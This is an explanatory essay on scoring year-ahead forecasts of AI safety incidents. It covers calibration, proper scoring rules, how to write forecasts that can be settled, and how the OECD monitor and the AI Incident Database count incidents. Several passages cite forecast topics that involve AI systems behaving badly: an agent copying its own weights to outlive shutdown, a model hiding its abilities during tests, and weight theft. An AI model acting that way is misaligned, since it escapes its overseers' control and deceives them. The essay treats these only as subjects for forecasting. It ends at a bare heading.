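# Scoring annual forecasts of AI safety incidents: how to tell whether the stated confidence was right

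## What an annual incident forecast claims, and what calibration means

An annual forecast of AI incidents predicts which harmful events involving AI systems will happen in a given year, or how many, and is published before that year begins or early in it. As a working definition, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment, or nearly does. This definition follows the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events. Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the EU's AI Act, for example, leaves out near misses.

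*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives 149 recorded AI incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of more than half each year. The figures come from the Stanford AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics on AI. The paper describes them as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and reporting laws apply only above high thresholds. So anyone who predicts "350 incidents next year" is predicting how many incidents a particular database will record, which is narrower than predicting how much harm AI will do.

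### Who publishes year-ahead forecasts

Some incident forecasts already appear in annual reports. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts, a few of which are about incidents. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. Another is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance has stopped. The authors grade each forecast a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss. None of the nine has a probability, so readers can count the hits but cannot check whether the authors' confidence was right. An outside commentator assigned personal probabilities to the previous year's forecasts in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, then opened prediction markets on them. Readers can use those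 numbers to check the confidence of the commentator and the traders, but not of the report's authors.

Failure-First, a research programme on the safety of robots and other AI with a physical body, attaches probabilities to its predictions. In *The 2027 Threat Horizon*, the programme makes five predictions about 2027, which it calls "falsifiable and time-bounded". It promises to reassess them in March 2027, when most of the year will still lie ahead.

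Surveys come closer to a regular yearly exercise, though mostly on other subjects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a survey, run with the group AI Digest, on benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% of respondents to the 2025 edition claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Surveys that do ask about harm tend to look much further ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasting, and 35% among the general public.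 If no such event occurs, nobody can settle those forecasts until the end of 2050.

Year-ahead forecasts can be checked quickly. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is about when AI will match people at most valuable work. It lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can check calibration without them. Forecasters of annual incidents can add another year of such forecasts every January.

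On forecasting platforms, members of the public either enter probabilities, which the site combines, or trade with each other. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many the OECD would record in healthcare from February to May 2026. *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, a market named after a forecast that Rob Toews made in Forbes for 2025, was vaguer. It showed a 48% chance. The market's creator had promised to follow whatever Toews later wrote, so strictly speaking the 48% was the traders' confidence that Toews would say his forecast had come true.

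Finally, statistical modellers fit a curve to past counts and extend it. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) does this with OECD data from January 2018 to October 2024. The OECD's monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, and its count passed 500 in a single month in late 2023, more than three times the Stanford AI Index's count for that whole year. The paper projects over 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst case and a fall below current levels in the best case. It presents these as scenarios that depend on regulation and doesn't state a probability that the actual count will fall between them.

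### Three things that go by the name of "confidence range"

A probability range applies to a single yes-or-no event. Failure-First's *Threat Horizon Digest* (2026), for example, gives a 50–65% probability that at least one maker of humanoid robots will face a workplace safety investigation before the end of 2026. Such an investigation will either happen or not, so there will be no observed percentage to compare with the range. It is also unclear whether the two ends reflect disagreement among forecasters or one forecaster's uncertainty about which probability to give, so whoever scores the forecast has to decide how to treat them.

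A prediction interval is a range for an unknown number, with a stated chance of containing it, such as "between 250 and 350 recorded incidents, with 90% confidence". Once the true count is known, it falls either inside or outside the range. The percentage is a separate figure from the two counts at the ends of the range. If the forecaster leaves it out, nobody can tell whether a count of 362 is a serious failure or one of the misses the forecaster expected.

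Some platforms collect the same information as probabilities for ranges of counts. Soon after the healthcare question opened in February 2026, the Good Judgment Open crowd gave 7% to a count of 75–104, 72.5% to 105–134, 18.5% to 135–164, and 2% to anything higher. Combining the two middle ranges gives a prediction interval of 105–164 with a stated probability of 91%. For comparison, the OECD had recorded 103 in the same months of 2025 and 59 in the same months of 2024.

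A confidence label is a word, such as "medium-high", that stands for a fixed probability range. In a single issue of its digest, Failure-First prints "HIGH" beside 70–80% for a forecast that attackers will tamper with an AI agent's tools to extract data, and beside 75–85% for a forecast about certification under the EU AI Act. This small difference does no harm because the numbers are printed, but a reader who saw only "HIGH" could not tell which range was meant. When a forecast gives no numbers, readers supply their own, and these vary widely. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most readings of "real possibility" ran from about 20% to about 80%.

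Probability ranges, prediction intervals and labels each need their own scoring method. For a probability range, the scorer compares the probabilities with a yes-or-no outcome. For a prediction interval, the scorer measures how wide it was and how far outside it the true number fell, if at all. A label can't be scored until someone translates it into the range it stands for, preferably before the outcome is known.

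### Calibration, sharpness and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. About 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability happen, and about 90% of the forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so a reader can't assess it from the forecasts alone. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, or how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, so a reader can measure it on the day of publication. Discrimination is the extent to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

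Suppose three people forecast the same twenty possible incidents, and six of the twenty happen.

| Forecaster | Probability given to each of ten events, of which five happened | Probability given to each of the other ten, of which one happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 30% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% |
| Cora | 90% | 10% |

Ada gave every event a 30% probability, and 30% of them happened. She is perfectly calibrated, but she hasn't told her readers which events are more likely than others. Ben is also calibrated, since half of his 50% events and a tenth of his 10% events happened, and he separated the likelier group from the less likely one. Cora separated the events as Ben did, so her discrimination equals his. Her probabilities are sharper than Ben's but miscalibrated, since only half of her 90% events happened.

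Ada's method is an established baseline. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasters with one who gives every event the overall frequency and so has no miscalibration and no discrimination. The paper calculates that frequency from the finished record, but Ada had to know it in advance. A real forecaster can use the past frequency instead, which makes a base-rate forecast, but it stays calibrated only while the past rate holds. Repeating the previous year's incident count would have given a forecast 84 too low for 2024 and 129 too low for 2025.

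Forecasters can use a cruder trick to get the right coverage with intervals. A forecaster who must give 90% intervals for ten different incident counts can make nine of them run from zero to a million and the tenth from three to four. The nine wide intervals will contain the true values and the tenth almost certainly will not, so coverage will almost certainly be 90%, even though the intervals give no useful information about the counts.

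Even very long records do not solve the problem. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts by each of four forecasters, only one of whom used all the available information correctly. They then ran a standard check of whether the outcomes fell evenly across the forecast distributions, and all four forecasters appeared to pass. One was the equivalent of Ada. Another handed each task at random to one of three students, of whom one aimed too high, one aimed too low and one was too uncertain, and their errors nearly cancelled out. Gneiting and colleagues therefore want forecasters to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The students are the more worrying case for incident forecasts, because a report that is overconfident about cyberattacks and underconfident about robots can look well calibrated when someone pools the two.

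Real forecasts, too, can have one of these qualities without the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from four institutions. The Belgian and Irish forecasters gave probabilities that were too high. The American agency NOAA was well calibrated and also the best of the four at telling days with a higher chance of a flare from days with a lower one.

### Why one outcome cannot show that "70%" was wrong

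A speaker in the podcast episode *How to Forecast the Future* points out that a single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster said 100% and the event did not happen, or said 0% and it did. If a forecaster gives an incident a 70% chance and the year ends without it, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it also implied a 30% chance that the incident would not happen.

A single outcome still gives some evidence for choosing between two competing forecasts. If the incident happens, the evidence favours a forecast of 90% over one of 10% by nine to one. It favours 70% over 60% by only seven to six, which is very weak evidence, and most disagreements among serious forecasters are about that small.

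An older objection is that an event that can happen only once has no probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, trace it to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and note that Bayesian methods let people report a probability as a degree of belief. A calibration check does not require settling that dispute. The first workplace investigation of a humanoid robot maker can happen only once, but a forecaster can say "70%" many times, about robots, stolen model weights and deepfakes. The check groups those forecasts and counts how often the event followed. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, and calling a single forecast calibrated is a common mistake.

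Forecasts with different probabilities can still be checked together. Adding up a forecaster's probabilities gives the number of events that forecaster expects to happen, which can be compared with the number that did. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes a total of 3.1 from the language model GPT-5-Pro for the ten State of AI forecasts for 2026. This check is weak, because the total can be right while the individual probabilities are badly off, but it works on the short lists that annual forecasters mostly produce. Checking each level of confidence separately would prove little on such a list, because nine or ten forecasts spread over several levels leave only two or three at each.

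### What a proper scoring rule is for

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and in this text a lower number is better. Some plausible rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a rule scores a forecast by the difference between the stated percentage and the outcome, with a yes counting as 100 and a no as 0. If a forecaster believes an incident is 70% likely and states 70%, she can expect a score of 30 seven times in ten and 70 three times in ten, an average of 42. If she states 100% instead, she can expect a score of 0 seven times in ten and 100 three times in ten, which gives her a better average of 30.

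A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds that such rules reward care as well as honesty, because forecasters can gain only by improving their probabilities, not by shading them.

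The choice of scoring rule matters even for authors who never expected anyone to score them. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) shows that only proper rules evaluate probabilities consistently, whatever their effect on anyone's behaviour. Under the plain-gap rule, a person who always said 100% would on average beat a person who correctly said 70%, even if neither had heard of the rule. Counting hits has a related fault, because it rewards authors for choosing safe predictions and gives a hit on a near-certainty as much credit as a hit on a long shot.

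Proper scoring rules weigh errors differently, so they can rank the same forecasters differently. In the solar flare comparison, the Korean and Irish forecasters swap places between two of these rules. A proper score also combines calibration and discrimination into one number, so a middling score may come from an overconfident forecaster who is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or from a cautious forecaster who is not. Calibration therefore has to be tested separately.

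### From forecast to judgement

The work has five steps: write, settle, score, test and judge. In writing the robot forecast, for example, the forecaster specifies in advance which authorities count, whether a routine inspection is an "investigation", and what the 50–65% means. After the deadline, someone settles the forecast by deciding from named sources whether the event happened, or declares it void if the question has lost its meaning. The scorer then applies the rule everyone agreed on beforehand. Testing has to wait for other settled forecasts, because testing means checking whether events happened about as often as the forecaster said they would, allowing for luck. Anyone judging the forecaster needs the results of that test to decide whether the stated confidence deserves trust and whether it improved on a base-rate forecast.

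## Writing a forecast that can be settled

A forecast can be settled if people who read its terms beforehand would agree at the end of the year on whether it came true. For everyday questions, a threshold, a date and a source are enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* replaces "Will Congress do a good job?" with a question about whether Congress's approval rating will exceed 40% on a given day. Incident forecasts need more detailed terms, because people disagree about what an incident is, whether AI caused it and when it happened.

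### What counts as an incident

The first part is the event, which many forecasters describe only as "an AI incident". This leaves the definition to whoever settles the forecast. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The two catalogues forecasters are most likely to use differ in ways that can change how a forecast is settled.

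The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes incidents from hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, to property, communities or the environment, to the running of critical infrastructure, or to legally protected rights, including intellectual property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

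The AI Incident Database includes both alleged harm and near harm, with no separate class for close calls. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define near harm as a chain of events that the system helped set off, that could readily have caused harm, and that something outside the system stopped. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

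In one of the guide's examples, a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money, and a bank employee steps in before the money leaves the account. Atherton and McGregor count this as near harm, and therefore as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, since the victim lost nothing. A forecast of "at least one AI voice-fraud incident" could therefore be true by one catalogue and false by the other. Some close calls are even harder to classify. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) describes a robotaxi that narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. The AI Incident Database's classification would depend heavily on whether a bystander or the car's own braking prevented the collision.

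The OECD's definition also covers some events that the AI Incident Database's rules exclude, such as breaches of intellectual property law during development. Its monitor has an entry, *Anthropic Secretly Scanned Millions of Books for AI Training* (2026), on a copyright case that ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. Atherton and McGregor tell the database's editors not to admit an event merely because someone collected data to train AI, yet the database holds *OpenAI's Training Data for LLMs Allegedly Comprised of Copyrighted Books*, about such a lawsuit. The database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a rule set that grows over time, so a forecaster who relies on them should name the version, such as version 2 of the guide, dated 1 October 2026.

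### Event, harm, AI involvement and population

A forecaster who wants to predict something narrower than "an incident" should describe an action that outsiders can observe. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, written for the forecasting platform's moderators, warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. A company whose product has just hurt someone is under that pressure, so "the company will recall the software" is a better criterion than "the company will admit that its AI was at fault." Waymo, for example, recalled its software after its robotaxis passed stopped school buses, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database.

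The school bus case also shows why a forecaster has to set a threshold of harm. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) counts the violations as an incident although nobody reported an accident. Atherton and McGregor would include a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension. A trader on the prediction market site Manifold set a much higher bar in *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, where a "serious incident" requires a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage. A low threshold brings in enough events to count, but many of them will be editors' judgement calls. Few events meet a high threshold, and police, courts and newspapers usually document them well. OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains the organisation's proposed definitions for higher tiers, including "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster".

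The degree of AI involvement is harder to specify. Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test, under which an event counts if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. That admits many events, but someone has to guess what would otherwise have happened. The Manifold trader was much stricter about incidents blamed on misaligned agents, requiring unambiguous proof that the system had acted maliciously and intentionally. Another user objected that no event would ever meet this standard, so the outcome would depend more on the judge than on what happened. A workable compromise is to require a written statement from an investigator, regulator, court or the operator that the system's action or output contributed to the harm. Some real incidents will still count as "no" because nobody made the attribution, so the forecaster should lower the probability accordingly.

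The place and population a forecast covers can change its probability as much as the event does. On the same Manifold page, traders gave a 77% chance to a deadly accident in 2025 involving an autonomous vehicle with a driver present, and 54% to one with no driver. A worldwide forecast covers more events, but settling it means searching the press in many languages, while a national one can often be settled from a regulator's records. The population should also be broad enough that nobody seems to be betting on harm to a particular person. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* bar questions about the deaths of individuals and discourage any that could give someone a reason to cause harm, with exceptions for matters of wide public interest.

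### Dates, source and judge

A forecast needs an opening date as well as a closing date, because otherwise nobody knows whether an event from before publication counts. Metaculus describes a question on whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The question's writer didn't know that the feature already existed when the question opened, and Metaculus had to withdraw the question from scoring. Dates should be absolute and include a time zone (Metaculus assumes UTC if the writer gives none).

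A harm may happen in December and become public in February, so the forecaster has to say whether the event, the report or both must fall within the year. If only the report counts, an injury from years ago can make a forecast for 2027 come true. If both must fall within the year, most harms from the last weeks won't count. It is better to require the event to happen in the year and a report to appear by a later cut-off, such as 31 March. Scoring then has to wait three months, and harms disclosed after the cut-off still won't count. Forecasters who take dates from the AI Incident Database should know that its editors prefer the date of the event, then the date when harm first occurred, and use the date of a lawsuit or news report only as a fallback.

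The forecast should also make clear whether it is about the source or about the events the source reports. "The number of incidents in the OECD's monitor" is a forecast about the monitor. "The number of people killed by driverless cars, according to the regulator" is a forecast about deaths, with the regulator as the best available source. Metaculus assumes that a question is about what actually happened unless its author specifies otherwise, and Metaculus staff replace a defunct source with an equivalent. Forecasters should override that default for counts from a database, because another database would give a different number. The terms should also specify whether the first published figure or the revised one counts. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a dispute over preliminary data that arose when a trader proposed to settle a market on a large earthquake as soon as the named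 agency had reported one.

Someone then has to apply the terms, and that person should be named before anyone knows the facts. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter to decide. By that point, each side already knows which reading it needs. An arbiter chosen that late can still be fair, and is a better choice than the forecaster.

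### Partial outcomes, voids and the probability

Rob Toews, whose Forbes column contained the prediction about a first AI safety incident, also predicted that robotaxis would win a double-digit share of ride-hailing in at least five large American cities in 2025. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025), he reported that they had done so in three cities, with 8% and 6% in two others, and marked the forecast wrong. He could do so without an argument because the forecast specified a number. A calibration check needs a yes or a no, not the "partial" that some authors award in such cases, and a grade invented afterwards tends to be generous. A forecaster who cares about the difference between three cities and none can write two forecasts with different thresholds.

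The rules for voiding a forecast need to be tighter than they usually are, because a forecaster who can withdraw failures after the fact will look well calibrated. Metaculus recognises two grounds for voiding a question. Either the facts remain unclear, for instance because press reports conflict, or the facts are clear but the question did not foresee them or rested on an assumption that turned out false. A lack of reports should not be a third ground. Nobody can prove that no chatbot contributed to a death anywhere in the world, so a judge who waits for that proof can only choose between "yes" and void, and Metaculus warns that such questions are biased. To avoid this, the terms should state that the forecast fails unless a qualifying report appears by the cut-off.

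The last part of a forecast is a single probability, dated and printed beside the wording. A forecaster may add a range to show how firm the probability is, but should mark which figure will be scored.

### Rewriting the Forbes forecast

At the end of 2024, Toews wrote that "the first real AI safety incident" would occur in 2025. According to the extract in *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, the Manifold market on this forecast, he thought the incident would most likely harm nobody. For example, a model might try to copy itself covertly to another server, or might hide its abilities during tests to avoid stricter scrutiny.

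A year later Toews marked the forecast wrong. The closest case was a cyberattack in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude to hack into organisations, but he ruled it out because people had set the goals. He wrote that no AI system had yet been seen "truly going rogue" and acting on its own goals in explicit conflict with its users' intentions.

That test was narrower than the forecast. In the 2024 example, the model hides its abilities to advance "whatever goals it has been given", but the 2025 test required the goals to be the system's own. Toews gained nothing from the change, since he ruled against himself, but traders on the market tied to his verdict had to guess how he would interpret his forecast. One wrote that they would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and the author weren't the judge. Someone else pointed out that a Tesla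 had already driven itself into a truck, which was arguably an AI safety incident. The Manifold trader who then wrote stricter versions ended up with 13 live options under the heading of AI safety incidents in 2025, priced from 33% to 77%.

Here is how Toews's forecast could have been written in December 2024.

1. Drop "first" and "real". "First" makes the outcome depend on everything that happened before 2025, and "real" on the judge's taste. "At least one" is enough.
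2. Choose one event. Self-copying is the easier of his two examples to observe. Hidden abilities can have a forecast of their own.
3. State that no harm is needed, and exclude experiments. Toews cited laboratory studies in which models had behaved deceptively, and did not regard them as incidents.
4. Replace goals with instructions. Metaculus recommends asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could give a definite answer, and lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that struggle to pass. An investigator can find out whether a person told the system to copy itself.
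5. Set the window, and a later cut-off for reports.
6. Name acceptable sources and independent judges.
7. Decide what happens to failed attempts and to conflicting accounts. Toews wrote "attempt", so attempts should count.
8. Give a probability. The 5% below is only an illustration.

The result is longer and duller:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2025 (UTC), anywhere in the world, at least one AI system in use commercially or inside a company will copy, or try to copy, its own weights to a computer its operator had not authorised it to run on, without any person telling it to. Tests and research experiments do not count, and the event need not cause harm. The forecast comes true if the developer, the operator or a government agency describes such an event in writing by 31 March 2026, and otherwise fails. Three named judges who made no forecast decide by majority. If the published accounts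 conflict on whether a person gave the instruction, and the judges cannot tell which is right, the forecast is void. The stated probability is 5%.

Toews could reasonably object that this covers only a fraction of what he had in mind. Metaculus handles this problem by asking several specific questions around the theme. A forecaster could write four or five forecasts like this one, then add another saying that at least one of them will come true. That last forecast comes close to the original idea, and anyone can settle it from the results of the others.

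### The Failure-First forecasts for 2027

Failure-First published its five predictions for 2027 on 19 March 2026 and a revised set five days later. Each prediction has a statement, a confidence label with a range, criteria for confirming it and usually a list of "failure modes", or ways it could fail even if the underlying trend were real. This is far more detail than most annual forecasters offer, and it makes the remaining faults easy to find.

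The best-specified forecast is about the EU's AI Act. Failure-First (2026) gave eight of ten AI providers its lowest compliance rating and forecasts, with a probability of 75–85%, that at least six will keep that rating through the end of 2027. The forecast is confirmed if six or more still have the rating and refuted if three or more have moved up. Because eight providers started with the lowest rating, these conditions cover every outcome. The result is "moot" if lawmakers materially amend the Act or enforcement is delayed. The forecast has two weaknesses: Failure-First will judge it by rerunning its own benchmark, and it plans to do so in March 2027, before the forecast period ends.

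The March 2027 review is too early to score the whole set, because most of the forecasts run to 31 December 2027. Forecasts of events that have already happened can be settled in March, but the other events may still happen. Suppose the chance of an event is the same every month and a forecaster correctly gives it a 75% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The chance that it will have happened by March 2027 is only about 55%. Scoring every absent event as a failure would make the forecaster look overconfident, while scoring only the events that had happened would count every scored forecast as a success. The March review can log early confirmations, but scoring should wait until 2028.

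The opening date is unclear as well. The documents describe the predictions as limited to calendar year 2027, but the statements read "by December 31, 2027", which would include an event in June 2026. The first version also refers to change "within twelve months", although it was published 21 months before the deadline. Under the same assumption of a constant monthly chance, 60% over twelve months becomes about 80% over 21. Readers can't tell which period the "60–75%" covers.

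The most striking fault is in the forecast about physical injury. It predicts that someone will be physically injured because an attacker has manipulated an AI-controlled machine, but its criteria also count near misses "if formally documented". This mismatch probably arose in revision. The first version concerned an autonomous vehicle "behaving unsafely", with no injury required, so it made sense to include near misses. The authors then changed the event to an injury and widened it from vehicles to every kind of robot, but kept the sentence about near misses. They also report that their confidence rose from 50–65% to 60–75%, but the two ranges are for different events.

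In other forecasts, too, the criteria are easier to meet than the headline or statement suggests:

| Forecast and range | Headline or statement | Enough to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, 60–75% | A person is physically injured | A formally documented near miss |
| Insurance, 50–65% | An "insurance crisis" | One analysis by a major reinsurer of AI risks hidden in existing policies |
| Combined attack, 45–60% | An attack on a system in production | A controlled research demonstration |
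| Humanoid robots, 45–60% | More than 10,000 deployed in commercial settings | Several independent reports of "tens of thousands" |

Failure-First calls the reinsurer's analysis the likeliest way for the insurance forecast to come true. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common faults of forecasting questions, and the reinsurer's analysis looks like one. A reader who sees "insurance crisis: confirmed" in 2028 will not expect the evidence to be a research paper. The robot forecast defines "humanoid" carefully (mobile, with at least two jointed arms that can handle objects), but its criteria mix robots shipped with robots deployed, and the fallback in the table can only produce a yes. A simple rule for "no" would be that the forecast fails if no named source reports more than 10,000 deployed robots by a set date.

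The first version also contained a forecast that some authority would publish a "binding or formally proposed" requirement to test how AI components behave together. A formal proposal would fully satisfy that statement, but the criteria count it only as "partial confirmation", and the credit for partial confirmation is never specified.

A revision can also make it unclear which forecasts are still in the set. In this one, the authors reassigned the number P11 from the testing requirement forecast to the insurance forecast, but they still track the testing forecast at a lower confidence of 20–30%. They also took a forecast about failures caused by combining components, held at 60–75%, and "absorbed" it into two others with different criteria. The introduction gives the number of predictions as seven, but eight follow. None of this is necessarily evasive, but a scorer has to decide whether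 a forecast that its authors dropped after five days still counts. The safest policy is to freeze each version, give every new wording a new number, and score the old forecasts alongside their replacements.

The labels are even less consistent here than in the programme's digest. "Low-medium" means 30–45% for the testing requirement, but 15–25% for the chance that at least five predictions come true.

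The lists of failure modes could be the most useful part of the format if the authors turned them into rules. For example, the list under the original vehicle forecast includes the possibility that incidents occur but companies don't disclose them. This is a sound reason to lower the probability, but in 2028 the authors could also use it to say that they had been right all along. Adding a sentence that counts undisclosed incidents as "no" would prevent that.

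### Counts, thresholds and deadlines

A forecaster can state the same expectation about AI incidents as a count, a threshold or a deadline, and the choice determines what a scorer can learn from the forecast.

A count gives the most information per forecast. If someone forecast a range of 250–350 for the Stanford AI Index's 2025 figure, the actual figure of 362 shows that the range was too low, and by how much. But the forecast depends completely on one database and how it counts incidents. Where a platform sets the bounds of a range, Metaculus advises leaving open any end beyond which the true value could conceivably fall, since otherwise forecasters can't express that possibility.

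A threshold discards most of that information. A forecast of "more than 300 incidents" would have been scored the same at 301, 362 or 900. But the judge rarely needs the exact total, and the forecast can be grouped with yes-or-no forecasts on other subjects in a calibration check. The forecaster should be unsure whether the count will pass the threshold. Almost anyone could forecast "more than 50 incidents" at 99% and be right, so being right would not be evidence of skill. Several thresholds for the same count, say 300, 400 and 500, recover much of the lost detail, but one surprising year can make all three forecasts fail together, so they are not three independent tests.

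Deadline forecasts suit events that have never happened, because there are no past cases to count. A forecast for "by 31 December 2027" resolves to a single yes or no, so an event in January is scored the same as one in December. Adding a second forecast for 30 June also tests the forecaster's timing. Another option is to ask for the date itself, with a probability for "later than 2027". The scorer can then see whether the event came sooner or later than expected, but if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the scorer can check only the "later than 2027" probability.

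### Panels of judges

Some of the most important incident forecasts have no reliable source to settle them. No agency publishes a list of cases in which an AI system acted against its operator's intentions, and the but-for test always requires someone to judge what would have happened without the system. Forecasters can avoid these questions or appoint people to answer them.

Metaculus settles some questions through Resolution Councils. A council is a person or group, named in the question's terms, with authority to choose the outcome that best fits those terms. If a member becomes unavailable, Metaculus may pick a replacement. It reserves councils for questions it thinks could rank in the top 1% on the platform by impact, and otherwise prefers questions its staff can settle in about 15 minutes.

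For annual incident forecasts, a standing panel that serves for several years has advantages over judges recruited for each dispute. The same people apply the same standard to every forecast, nobody can pick them for their known view of a particular case, and their rulings become precedents. Before the first forecasts are due, the panel could rule on a batch of past cases, such as the foiled voice-clone scam, the school buses and the toddler in San Francisco, and publish its reasons. Forecasters would then know roughly how it would rule on similar cases. An odd number of members avoids ties, and members should vote separately before they confer, so that the record shows how far they disagreed.

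The serious objection to using a panel is that forecasters end up predicting the panel's decisions, as traders on Toews's market had to predict Toews's. Written terms and published precedents reduce this problem but don't remove it. It is therefore best for a panel to decide only the one element that needs judgement, such as whether the AI's contribution was decisive, and to take dates, deaths and sums of money from ordinary records.

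## Deciding at year's end what happened

Whoever settles a forecast about AI incidents will mostly work from records that other people made for other purposes. The two main records for counts are the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, and the monitor now adds about as many incidents in a month as the database adds in a year.

### Two records of the same events

People submit public documents, such as press articles and court filings, to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide whether each document describes a new incident, adds to one already on file or falls outside the rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its annual incident counts from this database, including the figures given earlier of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Stanford HAI considers the records reliable, but notes that human review slows additions and that coverage leans towards English-language media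 and prominent cases. Atherton and McGregor add that harms inside private organisations, or in the course of ordinary administration, may be underrepresented. The total also depends on how much time a few people have, as modellers who built a forecast on the database noted that one person had compiled half of its reports.

The OECD does most of this work with software. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. One language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither, and a third checks whether a new event matches one already in the monitor. In Stanford HAI's chart of the results, incidents peak at 435 in January 2026 and average 326 a month over the preceding six months.

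The monitor misses anything that the news outlets in its feed don't cover, and it can count the same event more than once. It collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A death in March, a lawsuit over it in June and a verdict in November could become three entries, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors would attach all three reports to one incident. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily average as around 10 in one place and 30 in another, so forecasters should take their baseline from the monitor's data instead.

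Editors have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, and whether the database should hold one incident or one for each family. Large volumes of harmful output raise a similar problem. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate record for every image in a campaign, so a day of that output might add a single incident to the year's total.

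### More harm or more reporting

The annual count can rise because AI does more harm, because journalists cover a larger share of the harm, or because more of their articles reach the database. If harmful events increase by 20% and the share recorded increases by 25%, the count rises by 50% (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5). That is close to the growth in recent years, but nobody can tell from the count alone how much each factor contributed. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

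The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more attention. This is weak evidence that AI has become safer, because it compares incidents with the volume of AI news rather than with how much people use AI. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the percentage.

Media attention also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's data into 14 themes, some of which take up a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. Booth describes similar shifts in the AI Incident Database, where reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. A forecaster who predicted fewer discrimination incidents for 2025 may have understood something about discrimination or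 just been lucky that reporters were covering scams instead.

### The date on which someone reads the count

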